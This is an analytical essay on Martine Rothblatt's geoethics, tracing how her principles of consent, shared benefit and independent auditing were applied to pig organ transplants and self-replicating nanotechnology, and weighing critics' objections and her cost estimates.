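# Martine Rothblatt's geoethics: consent, shared benefit and independent monitoring for technologies that put the public at risk

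## Pig organs, public risk and the three principles of geoethics

Geoethics, as the American lawyer and biotechnology executive Martine Rothblatt uses the word, is a set of rules for technologies that help some people while putting others at risk. It extends medical ethics from the patient to populations that may suffer harm from a treatment they never received. Rothblatt developed the rules in *Your Life or Mine* (2003) for xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. She later applied them to molecule-sized machines and to minds that run in software.

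A pig's heart or kidney might save a patient who would otherwise die waiting for a human one. But it might also carry a virus that adapts to the human body, infects the patient's family and spreads among people who had no say in the operation. The worst case Rothblatt considers is a new pandemic like AIDS. In a 2005 lecture, which appears in Vita-More, Rothblatt and Blumberg (2006), *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, Rothblatt used the book's title, "your life or mine", for all questions in which saving one person's life may endanger another's.

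Surgeons want animal organs because human donors supply too few. The philosopher An Ravelingien (2006), in *Pig Tales, Human Chimeras and Man-Made Public Health Hazards*, a doctoral dissertation at Ghent University, counted 98,471 people on the American waiting list for organs. In the European countries that share organs through Eurotransplant, 565 people died waiting for a kidney in 2005. Pigs could in principle close the gap. Rothblatt (2023), in *Geoethics and Xenotransplantation*, gives three reasons for choosing them: their vital organs resemble ours in anatomy, they have large litters, and they have evolved separately from us for nearly 100 million years. Breeders alter the pigs' genes so that a human immune system will tolerate the organ. Surgeons in China and the United States have since put hearts, livers and kidneys from these pigs into living patients, and American regulators approved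 the first kidney and liver trials in 2025.

Transplants make it easier for infections to pass from animals to people, as diseases called zoonoses already do. A microbe on a farm has to get through a person's skin or gut and then past the immune system. A microbe in a transplanted organ starts inside the body, and the drugs that prevent rejection also weaken the patient's defences. Ravelingien singles out porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), which clean housing cannot eliminate because their sequences are part of the pig's own DNA. The fear is that a virus could, like HIV, cause no illness for years while spreading from person to person.

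When Rothblatt wrote, nobody could put a number on how likely that was. The most reassuring study followed 160 people who had received pig tissue or had contact with it, and found no case in which a PERV infected a patient. Two critics whom Ravelingien cites, Collignon and Purdy, pointed out that the same study found PERV in the blood of 30 patients, and that pig cells survived in 23 of them for up to eight and a half years. Most such exposures were also brief, and few grafts lasted long.

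Rothblatt and Ravelingien disagree about the virology. Rothblatt writes that one type, PERV-C, is essential for infecting human cells and that breeders can now produce pigs without it. In the laboratory work that Ravelingien summarises, types A and B infect human cells in a dish, while type C infects only pig cells. Type C is dangerous because it can recombine with type A into a hybrid that infects human cells more readily. On that account, pigs without PERV-C cannot produce the hybrid but may still carry A and B. The disagreement matters because Rothblatt now holds that surgeons need no agreement from outsiders if the pigs lack PERV-C and grow up in suitably clean conditions.

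### The argument of the book

The chapters of *Your Life or Mine* follow the order of Rothblatt's argument. Rothblatt starts from the premises that conventional solutions cannot end the organ shortage and that animal organs are, in the words of the publisher's summary, "the only realistic near-term technological answer". Rothblatt then discusses the infection risk, which falls on other people as well as patients, and objections to using pigs and mixing species. A chapter on the right to life covers society's obligation to provide health care, including xenotransplantation. Rothblatt then asks whether the procedure is worth the risk before proposing the geoethical solution, which allows transplants on terms that the people exposed to the risk can accept.

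The right-to-life chapter matters more to the argument than its place in the middle suggests. Rothblatt thinks patients have a claim on society for treatment, so banning the operations would wrong them too. If they had no such claim, a government could ban the operations and there would be no dilemma.

Rothblatt uses two precedents, which Ravelingien reports, to argue about whether the risk is worth taking. The first is antibiotics, which doctors gave out from the 1940s although they knew that careless use could breed resistant bacteria. Resistant strains now kill people in growing numbers, but hardly anyone wants to ban antibiotics, because the drugs save lives and the public trusts health authorities to contain the damage. The second is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Leading molecular biologists voluntarily halted some of that research, then met at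 Asilomar in California in February 1975 and sorted experiments by risk. They allowed clearly safe experiments on an open bench and restricted possibly dangerous ones to confined areas. Rothblatt concludes that xenotransplantation can proceed ethically if a worldwide system to detect and restrict outbreaks is in place first.

At least two reviews of the book appeared in academic journals, one by Harold Vanderpool, a historian of medicine at the University of Texas (*Book Review*, *Politics and the Life Sciences*, 2007), and one by Ravelingien (*The world is my patient*, 2005). Ravelingien's dissertation of the following year replies in detail to the precedents. Penicillin had proved effective against common and sometimes fatal bacteria before doctors used it widely, and the first warnings about resistance came only after soldiers had received it. With recombinant DNA, the Asilomar case, scientists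 could foresee the hazard and were in a position to prevent it. Ravelingien holds that people who develop a technology have a special duty to remove the dangers they can foresee, and xenotransplantation is much closer to the Asilomar case. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the antibiotics comparison, since the public tolerates resistance partly because nobody knowingly chose it at the start.

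Rothblatt proposed a Global Enforcement Organization for Xenotransplantation, or GEOX. Countries too poor to monitor new infections would allow random blood sampling of their people. In exchange they would receive basic health care support and a share of the transplants, all paid for by a tax on each organ sold. Ravelingien calls this the most ambitious and well-considered attempt to even out the burdens and benefits, but notes that the tax, which Rothblatt expected to yield about $13 per head in low-income countries, would cover little of the cost of clean water, essential medicines, maternity care and sanitation. Ravelingien would prefer a global body for pandemics of every origin, because so many people in those countries already die of infections unrelated to transplants.

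The premise that no other remedy will do is the weakest in the book. Ravelingien reviews many alternatives: rules that raise the rate of donation after death, more living donors, payment for organs, artificial organs, and tissue grown from stem cells. One forecast put animal organs eight years ahead of stem-cell technology. Ravelingien points out that eight years is a short wait for a new technology, and that tissue grown from a patient's own cells might avoid both rejection and pig viruses. Prevention could do more good than any of these, since tobacco, alcohol, bad diets and inactivity cause much of the disease that ends in organ failure. But it comes too late for people who are already ill and does not help those born with a failing organ.

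Pig organs could even make the waiting list worse for a time. If they last only months, their recipients go back on the list for a human organ, often as urgent cases ahead of others. The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, simulated this for artificial hearts and found that deaths on the waiting list would rise temporarily if the devices were only a stopgap. As for "near-term", the transplant surgeon Roy Calne doubted in 2005 that useful animal organs would arrive within five to ten years, and he was correct.

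Rothblatt's dilemma remains even if pig organs are not the only way to save patients, as long as they would save some whom no other treatment will reach in time. But the more people doctors can save by other means, the less risk they can reasonably ask the public to accept.

### The three principles

Rothblatt presented a first version of the principles in the 2005 lecture. Two years later, she listed them alongside the rules of medical ethics in a table in Lynch and Rothblatt (2007), an issue of *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* made up of two separate articles. The left and middle columns below follow that table, and the right column describes each principle.

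| Rule in medical ethics | Principle in geoethics | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy, beneficence, "non-malfeasance" | Consent | Those likely to be affected agree beforehand, directly or through representatives |
| Justice | Benefit (called "equipoise" in the table) | Those who bear the risk gain from the technology |
| Peer review | Assurance | An independent party checks that the terms of consent and benefit are kept |

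Medical ethicists usually treat beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and respect for the patient's own choices as separate duties. Rothblatt combines them into one. She argues that a procedure should take place only if it is meant to benefit the person affected. Because people disagree about what benefits them, the doctor has to ask, and anyone who says yes must by definition believe the procedure is good for them. The last step doesn't follow. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother consents to an operation that does her body no good, and she may know this. Her consent shows that she accepts the risk, but it doesn't show that she benefits.

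In an ordinary hospital, the patient who takes the risk is also the one who hopes to get better. In xenotransplantation they can be different people, so only the outsider's agreement can justify the risk to them. A patient consents only for themselves, but for self-replicating machines Rothblatt would accept the agreement of governments or of a body such as the World Health Organization, since asking everyone on Earth is hardly possible.

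The benefit principle departs further from its medical source, the principle of justice, which means treating similar patients similarly. Rothblatt's principle is closer to compensation, since a population that runs a risk must receive a stake in the technology to balance it. In the 2005 wording, the technology must help the worse off most, on the reasoning that they will suffer most if something goes wrong. "Equipoise" is an unfortunate name for this principle because in clinical research the word means real uncertainty about whether a treatment is as good as the alternatives, and Rothblatt uses it in that standard sense in 2023.

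Assurance extends the review that a hospital's ethics board or a group of expert colleagues gives to an unusual procedure. Rothblatt argues that even scientists acting in good faith will be tempted to cut corners on what they promised, because they want to save patients or become famous, so someone outside the project must watch them throughout. Lynch and Rothblatt give this watchdog a long-term contract that the developer cannot cancel, with the power to audit, monitor and enforce.

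Rothblatt's 2023 chapter changes the principles to diversity, unity and viability. Unity is roughly consent, and viability is assurance. Diversity, which comes first, is the freedom of technologists to offer transplants under medical direction. The benefit principle is no longer separate, but a fair share of organs for patients abroad remains as a sensible condition to impose if a transplant carried a real risk of a pandemic. These changes are substantial, and Rothblatt made them as an executive of United Therapeutics, a company that develops pig organs.

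### Beck, Rawls and Habermas

Rothblatt starts from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea that risk is the "pollution" of technology. A new technology produces danger along with its benefits, much as a factory produces smoke along with its goods. If some danger always remains, demanding perfect safety amounts to banning all technology, and the useful questions are who bears the risk and what they get in return.

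The benefit principle comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks which rules people would choose if they did not know what their place in society would be, and argues that they would protect the worst-off position. The editor's note in Vita-More and colleagues compares this to a card game in which the rules should come from those who might be dealt the worst hand. For Rothblatt, the worst-off are the people most exposed when the technology fails.

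Rothblatt takes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of democratic discussion, the idea that a policy needs agreement among the people it affects. The 2007 article also credits Habermas with the rule about the worst off, which blurs an important difference between him and Rawls. Rawls's agreement is imaginary, so a philosopher working alone could conclude that villagers in a poor country would accept a certain risk without ever asking them. Habermas wants an actual discussion in which the villagers may refuse. The consent principle makes sense only if the agreement is actual, so it can conflict with the rule about the worst off, because people may turn down a bargain that treats them generously.

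Other writers use the term "geoethics" differently. In *Updating Geoethics* (2007), the futurist Jamais Cascio uses it for a set of guidelines for human behaviour that can alter the planet's air, oceans, rocks and ecosystems, with principles such as reversibility and foresight. Cascio notes that two Czech researchers, Václav Němec and Lidmila Němcová, had used the term since 1991 for the ethics of mining and mineral resources.

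### From viruses to machines

On 20 July 2005 Terasem Movement, which Rothblatt founded, held the First Annual Workshop on Geoethical Nanotechnology. Speakers included Barry Blumberg, who discovered the hepatitis B virus, and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More. The inventor Ray Kurzweil responded to Rothblatt's lecture. The second workshop followed a year later at Terasem's retreat in Lincoln, Vermont. Terasem also published *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, with Rothblatt as editor-in-chief, so much of the early writing on geoethics comes from Rothblatt's circle.

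Rothblatt defined molecular nanotechnology at the workshop as the ability to program matter with molecular precision, which excludes very small particles in paint or sunscreen. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers" that would build things molecule by molecule. Núñez-Mujica, Blumberg and colleagues (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, mention food, clothes, tools and solar panels among the possible products. An assembler could make such things without copying itself, just as a car factory makes cars without building more factories. Self-replicating nanotechnology is the special case in which a machine's products include more machines of the same kind. If their number doubled each round, one machine would become more than a billion after thirty rounds.

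In the worst outcome, called "grey goo", runaway replicators consume all living matter on Earth to make more copies of themselves. Such machines remain hypothetical. In a 2007 article, Rothblatt expected medical robots of this size by 2020 at the latest, but they had not arrived by then. By 2005, several specialists had argued that manufacturing would not need self-replication, at least at first. Kurzweil thought self-replication would be developed anyway for defence, because only machines that multiply could reach a hostile swarm everywhere in time, much as immune cells multiply against an infection. He added that an attacker might then corrupt the defending machines' software and turn them against whatever they were protecting.

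A nanomachine that can copy itself resembles a pig virus, because the release of either in one laboratory or hospital can endanger people on another continent. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had drafted guidelines that prohibited self-replication outside a controlled environment. Rothblatt wanted to permit it there, for example to limit the damage from natural disasters, provided that representatives of everyone at risk had agreed.

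## Consent: who must agree, and through whom

If a pig virus or a self-replicating machine could reach everyone alive, someone has to give or refuse consent on their behalf. From 2005 onwards, Rothblatt proposed several consent procedures for self-replicating nanotechnology. They differ a good deal in who decides and in whether those deciding can refuse.

### The Foresight guidelines and IntelRep

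The first proposal was a reply to the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Rothblatt drew as a flowchart in her 2005 lecture (*Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, 2006). Under the guidelines, machines that cannot copy themselves may go ahead if they are safe for workers, the public and the environment and do not threaten national security. Machines that can copy themselves must stay in a controlled environment, and their operator must track where they have been and what they have done. The guidelines ban the work if either condition fails. Even if both are met, the operator must be an "ethical party", which Rothblatt took to mean someone with top marks on the institute's scorecards, which professionals, companies and governments would use to rate themselves from zero to five. The institute hoped that the rules would in time become specific enough to enforce by law, through laboratory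 certificates, random inspections, insurance and penalties that rise with the risk.

Rothblatt doubted that the institute could have both minimal regulation and a specific consequence for every level of risk, since more exact rules are longer. The guidelines also treated self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half of them dealt with it. Rothblatt suspected that developers meant to calm the public by banning the frightening machines and then carry on with the others. The more serious complaint was that a ban ignores how the machines might help against natural harm. Rothblatt said people dwell on deaths that other people cause, while the Asian tsunami had killed 150,000 and hunger killed 20,000 a day. A Venezuelan contributor to the journal, Núñez-Mujica (2006), thought the guidelines excellent in general but no protection for developing countries whose economies cheap nanotechnology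 might ruin. The flowchart also has no step for asking the people at risk whether they agree.

Rothblatt's alternative was IntelRep, the International Self-Replicating Technology Organization. A treaty would give it the exclusive right to produce self-replicators worldwide. Rothblatt modelled it on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that sold satellite communications to a body in each country, which resold them to users. IntelRep would sell the products of self-replication to its members in the same way. Each country that signed would get a nominal share and could buy more. It could also appoint a private company to represent it, as the United States did with Comsat. Rothblatt imagined the United States buying 20 to 30 per cent.

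Investors would provide the money. If the exclusive rights were worth $100 billion at the time, Rothblatt said, a public offering of a substantial part of the shares would pay for three competing laboratories, one each for Asia, the Americas and the Euro-African land mass. Rothblatt wanted a profit motive because managers with something to gain will take risks that bureaucrats avoid. Members would receive training, products and a return on their investment. In exchange, they would let IntelRep monitor nanotechnology companies on their territory, prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly, and screen customers for signs of misuse.

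Rothblatt counts joining as consent. A government would consent once, for a whole class of technology, before anyone knew which machines the laboratories would build. Rothblatt gives no voting rules, so it is unclear whether a country with a nominal share could stop anything afterwards. A country could decline to join, but the treaty would take effect after a few signatures and the laboratories would start work right away. It would then face the same danger from runaway machines as its neighbours, with no share of the profits and no part in making the rules. Rothblatt expects everyone else to sign up once the United States, Britain and China have done so. They may well do so, but largely because staying out would not make them any safer, and a signature given for that reason is hard to count as free consent.

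The lecture's worked example is a disaster-relief machine that copies itself in the open. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2025), the text of a talk to the 2009 workshop, describes what that might involve. In a field of rubble, the machines would turn whatever lay around them into building material, much as grey goo would, but under someone's control. Rothblatt applies three tests to the idea. The machines would meet the first, helping those most at risk, because that is their purpose. To meet the other two, the victims' representatives would have to consent and an outside organisation would have to monitor compliance.

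The second answer is too narrow. If the machines spread past the disaster area, they also put people who never needed rescuing at risk, and the victims' representatives cannot consent for those people. A government with thousands of citizens under the rubble is also in a weak position to refuse. IntelRep addresses the first problem only for people who live in member countries.

Kurzweil liked the proposal and thought the world would need an organisation with the judgement to tell defence from attack. The self-replicating defences he argues for would make refusal even harder, because they work only if they are present everywhere, including in countries that do not want them. A population could have good reason not to want them. Drexler, whom Lewis quotes, feared that governments would use such systems to suppress much more than terrorism.

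Nobody adopted IntelRep. Mulhall (2009), in *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk*, said he had heard no better idea since Rothblatt proposed it, and urged Terasem to promote it to governments or find someone who would. He also listed reasons to doubt that it would work: dictatorships "do not play by the rules", national security depends on secrecy, and companies hide their inventions until they can patent them.

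### Governments, regulators and experts

Rothblatt (2007) proposed that existing institutions, namely governments and the World Health Organization, should give consent. She was discussing cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, and self-replicating medical robots that might one day repair the body from inside.

The practical instructions in the same article require less. Developers satisfy the consent principle by showing regulators that their procedures are fail-safe, which amounts to getting a licence rather than consent. A regulator judges whether a device is safe, whereas someone who is free to refuse may do so for any reason, including that reviving the frozen is not worth even a small risk to the living. A regulator also answers to one country, so a licence granted in Washington to a company in Florida doesn't mean that anyone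 in Brazil has agreed.

Rothblatt's fail-safes matter more here than the licence. The robots could shut down when they receive a radio signal at the edge of the operating suite, or they could depend on a constant "heartbeat" signal that reaches them only inside it. A second boundary, scans of the revived patient and a limited lifetime for the robots would add further protection. If all this worked, the robots would endanger nobody outside the suite, and little would require the consent of the rest of the world.

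In another 2007 essay, Rothblatt writes that if an action is likely to affect many people, a representative democratic process can consent on their behalf. If it is unclear whether the action will affect anyone else, an expert group gives an opinion on the likelihood. If the experts judge that likelihood too low to require consent and the harm happens anyway, the person responsible is "geoethically clean".

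Some filter of this kind is unavoidable, since almost anything a person does could conceivably hurt a stranger. But the filter also lets the experts decide whether the consent principle applies at all. If they decide it doesn't, the developer escapes blame, even though the people harmed had no chance to dispute that opinion. IntelRep, by contrast, at least required every member government's signature.

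### Asilomar without a treaty

In a lecture of July 2008, Rothblatt left consent almost entirely to experts. She argued that the world had already solved the problem of self-replicating nanotechnology when biologists agreed rules for recombinant DNA at Asilomar (Rothblatt, 2010). Those rules set four levels of risk: minimal, low, moderate and high. An experiment is low risk if the new organism will not change the ecological behaviour of the recipient species, make it much more likely to cause disease, or prevent doctors from treating an infection. An experiment is high risk if it poses a serious biological hazard to laboratory staff or the public.

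Rothblatt classed the robots for cryonic revival as low risk. She reasoned that they are a mechanical counterpart of recombinant DNA, that making them toxic would be illogical because they are meant for a human body, and that they would not affect the world's ecology. They did not qualify as minimal risk, because they replicate unnaturally. Rothblatt first offered this classification as a tool for an organisation like IntelRep, but by the end of the lecture she treated such an organisation as unnecessary. She concluded that scientific meetings could establish that the risk was low, that no treaty was needed, and that researchers had "a green light" for experiments.

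The classification depends mostly on the robots' purpose. The same reasoning would clear a pig kidney, which a surgeon also intends for a human body and does not want to be infectious. The danger in both cases is an accident. A year later Rothblatt (2009) addressed accidents more directly, proposing that biological nanobots should stop working in the open air and mechanical ones on contact with the chemistry of living things. In the same lecture, Rothblatt exempted colonising the galaxy, which would have to "break free of the Asilomar constraints" because the probes must copy themselves from world to world.

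At the same 2009 workshop, Lewis explained why Asilomar had succeeded. The organisers asked only which kinds of containment would make the experiments acceptably safe, a question science could in principle answer. They set aside other matters, including who bore the risks and who collected the profits. Most of the scientists thought the risk was small, although they had little hard data, and they turned out to be correct. Lewis knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar.

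Those are the matters geoethics is supposed to settle. Critics later complained that scientists had regulated a technology of great public importance without including anyone else. Lewis defends the organisers, arguing that a wider meeting would never have dealt with the safety question and that biotechnology "might have been stillborn". But he wonders whether a parallel public discussion would have softened the later quarrels over genetically modified food and stem cells. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can manage a new risk well, but not that the public agreed to the risk, since nobody asked them.

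Lewis also thought the comparison with nanotechnology was weak. Recombinant DNA existed in 1975, and researchers had stopped work until they had rules. He estimated that self-replicating machines were still decades away, and nobody was waiting for guidelines on containing them. In his view, fear of accidental grey goo had been a "red herring" since 1988. He expected weapons, surveillance and the loss of most people's livelihoods to matter more, and a scale of laboratory containment does not address any of these.

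### SAGAN

Rothblatt combined experts and the public in a later proposal, the Society for Accelerating Geoethical Advances in Nanotechnology (SAGAN). The proposal's date is uncertain. A notice of IEET's *8th Annual Virtual Workshop on Geoethical Nanotechnology in Second Life* (2012) lists a talk by Rothblatt titled "Geoethical Rules for Nanotechnological Advances", and the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* published an article with the same title in 2013. The similar subject suggests that the SAGAN slides may belong to that talk, but does not prove it.

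SAGAN would have to rule on each proposed technology within 100 days. If it could foresee no material harm, it would have to approve the technology. If it could foresee harm, the developer would need the consent of a majority of the people at risk, and nobody could impose the risk without it. A country could give this consent through its own political process or an opinion survey.

This is stronger than the Asilomar lecture in one respect, because people who face a foreseeable harm can say no and have their refusal count. It is also more specific than IntelRep, because they would be voting on a particular technology. But the public votes only on dangers that SAGAN has already recognised, so a technology whose danger SAGAN misses goes ahead without a vote.

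Pig organ transplants show how hard that finding could be to make. Sparrow (2009), in *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice*, points out that even a long run of successful transplants would not prove the risk negligible, since a retrovirus can stay silent for years, and that probably the only way to learn the size of the risk is to take it. A panel with 100 days could reasonably say either that it foresees a pandemic, because virologists have described how one might start, or that it foresees no material harm, because the chance is very small. The first finding sends the question to the public and the second requires approval. Without a probability threshold, the outcome would depend on who sat on the panel.

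The presumption in favour of approval follows the proactionary principle, which the futurist Max More presented at the 2005 workshop (printed in the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, second issue, 2006). More opposed the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it causes harm. He thought this made every new idea guilty until its inventor proved it innocent. He said regulators already lean towards restriction, because an official who approves a drug that deforms children ends up in the newspapers, as happened with thalidomide, but hardly anyone notices an official who keeps a useful drug off the market. More placed a high value on the freedom to innovate. He wanted decision-makers to count the harm from restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct harm, and to keep any restriction in proportion to the danger.

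A deadline and a duty to approve are sensible remedies for the bias More describes. His principle fits badly with consent, though, because he wanted decisions to follow science and not be governed by people's fears, while the consent principle gives a frightened population the right to refuse. SAGAN reconciles the two by applying More's principle until the experts find harm and Rothblatt's afterwards. More also recommended appointing a devil's advocate to prepare the case against every major decision. This would improve the first stage, since the advocate could argue for the people whom a finding of "no harm" would leave out. By 2014 Rothblatt had moved on to another model, and an abstract in the Terasem Journals describes private and public aviation regulation as the basis for a "safe harbor" for nanotechnology.

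### Consent for the whole world

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, objects to *Your Life or Mine* on grounds that apply to all of these procedures. He argues that a pig organ puts the whole world's population at risk, so everyone has a right to take part in the decision, and consulting them about their attitudes is not enough. But no institution has the democratic standing to decide for them, because it would have to represent the interests of every living person and decide only after an informed debate in every country.

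The World Health Organization and IntelRep both fall short of this, since each would represent governments, many of them unelected. SAGAN's opinion survey could at least reach people whose rulers ignore them, if those rulers allowed an honest survey, but on Sparrow's account a survey is only consultation.

Sparrow notes that Rothblatt's book moves quickly from the credentials a global body would need to a "role-play" of how its members might negotiate. This raises the question of whether it is enough to ask what the world *would* say. He doubts that a real global majority would agree to transplants alone, because most people are too poor ever to receive one and would suffer most in an epidemic. He accepts that they might well agree if they were also offered basic health care, as Rothblatt proposed. But he argues that rich countries already owe the poor that health care and are partly responsible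 for the lack of it, so making it conditional on accepting a new danger exploits people too poor to refuse. He wants the health care provided before anyone asks for their consent.

Rothblatt holds that populations are better placed to bargain than patients. A patient faces the surgeon alone and may be dying, while a government can hire its own virologists, wait, and demand better terms. Rothblatt also argues that democracies already accept other risks by majority, without every citizen's agreement. Traffic and power stations kill people who never voted for them, and few would call every such death a violation of consent. This second argument somewhat weakens Sparrow's claim that his dilemma arises as long as there is any risk of infection at all. Applied evenly, that standard would require the world's permission for international air travel, which spreads diseases every year.

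The first argument holds for a large, rich country with good laboratories, but a country without clean water, the case Sparrow describes, bargains more like the patient. Within any country, the negotiators hold the bargaining power, and they may not be the people most exposed to the risk.

SAGAN requires only a bare majority to consent, which seems too little for the permanent risks Rothblatt set out to govern. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's voters accept self-replicating machines for disaster relief and 40 per cent do not. In ordinary politics the losers put up with the result because they can campaign, go to court and win next time. But a machine that has spread through the soil, or a virus that has settled in the population, will still be there after they win. The analogy with medicine also fails here, since a majority of patients on a ward cannot volunteer another patient for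 an experiment. Majority rule is a reasonable way to accept risks that a later majority can withdraw.

Suppose the whole country agrees but its neighbour refuses. SAGAN forbids imposing a risk where consent has failed, so if the machines could cross the border, the project must stop. One small state could then block a technology that billions of people want, or sell its agreement for whatever it could get. This resembles More's warning that global regulation might impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. If the project goes ahead anyway, the neighbour's refusal has no effect. Rothblatt's appeal to democracy does not resolve the problem, because a majority in one country has no authority over another.

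A neighbouring country cannot protect itself by banning the technology at home either. Sparrow observes that patients would travel abroad for a pig organ and bring the risk back with them. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the same point about machines at the 2005 workshop, describing a factory the size of a penny that a traveller could carry through customs and use to build larger ones. Treder concluded that the world needed international agreements before the technology arrived, but feared that the technology would arrive first.

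Rothblatt's 2007 fail-safes come closest to giving the neighbour a refusal it can enforce. If medical robots work only inside the operating suite, a country can keep them out by not building the suites. But a relief machine would need a switch that worked reliably across an entire disaster zone, and a pig virus that had adapted to people could not be switched off.

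## Benefit and assurance: what the people at risk receive and who checks

People who cannot switch off a danger can still ask for something in return for living with it (Rothblatt's benefit principle) and for an auditor to monitor whoever created it (her assurance principle). Over the years, Rothblatt asked developers to give less but set stricter requirements for the auditor.

### From helping the worst off to selling worldwide

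The 2005 lecture set the hardest test, which requires a technology to help the worse off more than it helps anyone else. Suppose a pig kidney gives a rich patient ten more years of life and gives a poor villager slightly cheaper medicine. The kidney fails the test because the rich patient gains more. Taken literally, the test rules out almost any expensive treatment unless the developer adds a large benefit for the poor, such as the basic health care that *Your Life or Mine* attached to pig organs.

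Two articles from 2007 relaxed this in different ways. In *Hybriduality and Geoethics*, an action should raise the satisfaction of everyone it affects, so the poor no longer have to gain most. This could mean that each person must end up more satisfied, in which case a single unhappy villager would be enough for the action to fail. It could also mean that only total satisfaction must rise. The patients' relief could then outweigh the villagers' fear, and the people bearing the risk might receive nothing.

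The other article, on reviving frozen patients, calls for "related benefits" for those most at risk. In the issue Lynch and Rothblatt share, these are medical surveillance and health care for populations that have neither. The poor may gain less than the patients, but the developer owes them specific benefits.

A year later Rothblatt still held that the benefits had to reach the whole world, but thought commerce was "probably the best way" to spread them, because companies want more revenue and therefore more customers. Rothblatt warned that government secrecy might spread the harm and keep the benefits from the public. But companies look for customers who can pay, and the people most exposed to a failure may be the ones who can't. Rothblatt's own company, United Therapeutics (2026), reported sales of $781.5 million for the first quarter of the year, of which $744.2 million, or 95 per cent,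 came from the United States. Those sales are of medicines, mostly for lung disease, and pig organs might spread differently. But a transplant needs a surgical team and lifelong drugs, which gives no reason to expect that it would reach poor countries sooner.

Under the SAGAN proposal, the people at risk bargain for whatever they want in exchange for their consent, and there is no separate benefit principle. This is attractive because villagers know better than a developer in Maryland whether they would prefer a clinic, money or fewer machines.

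What the people at risk can get depends on what happens if they refuse. If a refusal stops the project, the developer will pay up to what the project is worth. If the developer can work elsewhere and the danger can still cross the border, a country that refuses carries the same risk and gets nothing, so it does better to accept almost any offer. Poor countries are in this weaker position with pig organs, because surgeons in New York and Boston need nothing from them. SAGAN's veto would in theory make their refusal count, but only once its experts had found a foreseeable harm. The "related benefits" version protected poor populations better, because it set a minimum that did not depend on how well they negotiated.

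### What it would cost to revive the frozen

Rothblatt (2007) worked out what both principles would require in one case, self-replicating medical robots that might revive people from cryonic storage. She wanted to avoid another disaster like AIDS. She blamed its spread on the lack of any system for spotting new viruses, on prejudice that led societies to ignore visible illness among gay men, drug users and Haitians, and on the lack of basic health care in much of the world. The developer would therefore have to pay for equipment to detect escaped robots and for clinics in places that had none.

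She assumed one hospital for every 10,000 of the world's six billion people, and that a billion people lacked meaningful care. She used an endowment that pays 5 per cent a year to cover the cost of the auditors alone. The last column below applies the same method to every recurring cost.

| Item | Quantity and price | Rothblatt's cost | Cost with yearly items endowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors in hospitals | 600,000 at $100 each | $60 million, once | $60 million |
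| Health stations in poor areas | 100,000 at $10,000 a year | $1 billion a year | $20 billion |
| Auditors | 10 at $200,000 a year | $40 million endowment | $40 million |
| Total | | about $1.1 billion | about $20.1 billion |

Rothblatt calls the $1.1 billion a "reasonably attainable start-up cost" and notes that mobile phone companies pay several times more for rights to part of the airwaves. But her total combines two one-time payments with only one year's funding for the health stations. Paying the auditors $2 million a year requires $40 million in the bank. At the same rate of return, paying for the health stations at $1 billion a year would require $20 billion, bringing the whole budget to about eighteen times her figure.

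Even $20 billion is probably too low. An endowment that spends all its interest does not grow with prices, and at 3 per cent inflation its income would buy half as much after 24 years. To keep pace, it could spend only about 2 per cent a year, which raises the sum needed to $50 billion. The stations also have a very low budget of $10,000 for every 10,000 people, or one dollar a person. That has to cover a health worker, basic medicines and a prefabricated solar-powered building with a telemedicine link. There is no money to repair or replace the hospital monitors.

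A successful biotechnology company such as United Therapeutics could afford to open the clinics but could not guarantee that they would stay open. In March 2026 United Therapeutics agreed to buy back about $1.5 billion of its own shares, so it could cover Rothblatt's start-up cost, but its total assets were $6.7 billion, a third of the endowment. Under the 2007 terms, the auditors would be paid even if the developer went bankrupt, but the villagers would lose their health care because the clinics depend on a new payment every year.

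Part of the spending on benefits also pays for safety. Rothblatt wants medical help at the stations partly to give rural people a reason to come in, so that staff can check them for stray robots. That check protects the villagers too, but a developer who releases a dangerous machine should pay to look for it in any case. The villagers' compensation is therefore less than the full billion dollars.

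### An auditor the developer cannot dismiss

The assurance principle protects the auditor from the company it watches. The contract is long-term and non-cancellable, so the developer can't threaten to end it after a bad report. The money is in place from the start because a developer who paid year by year could withhold the fee. The auditors therefore get paid, as Rothblatt puts it, "even if there were disagreements between the two organizations". The SAGAN version adds the power to stop operations, since an auditor without it might foresee an accident and only be able to report it.

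The weak point is that the developer chooses the auditor and could pick a lax one, whom the contract would protect from dismissal just as it would a strict one. Letting a regulator or the people at risk appoint the auditor would fix this at little cost. The monitoring staff is also too small, since Rothblatt budgets ten people to monitor one nanotechnology facility, while the developer's promises cover 700,000 hospitals and health stations.

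IntelRep, the treaty organisation Rothblatt proposed in 2005, would have failed this standard. It would own the laboratories, sell what they made and police everyone else. It would therefore have good reason to find fault with rivals but little reason to report a leak from its own best-selling machine, especially as its member countries would be shareholders and would lose money. The bold managers she wanted for it would also make poor inspectors. By 2008 she was asking for a third party to audit containment, and compared this to the certification that recombinant DNA laboratories already undergo.

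In Terasem Journals in 2014, Rothblatt used aviation as the model for a "safe harbor". As she had explained in the 2008 lecture, the public in a safe harbor gives up any claim to absolute safety in exchange for some management of the risks, and developers get predictability and permission to work in certain places at certain times. Flying fits that description well because people accept that some aircraft will crash, and in return a public authority certifies each design, licenses the pilots and can ground a whole fleet. In the United States a separate board investigates accidents, so the agency that approved an aircraft is not the final judge of its own decision.

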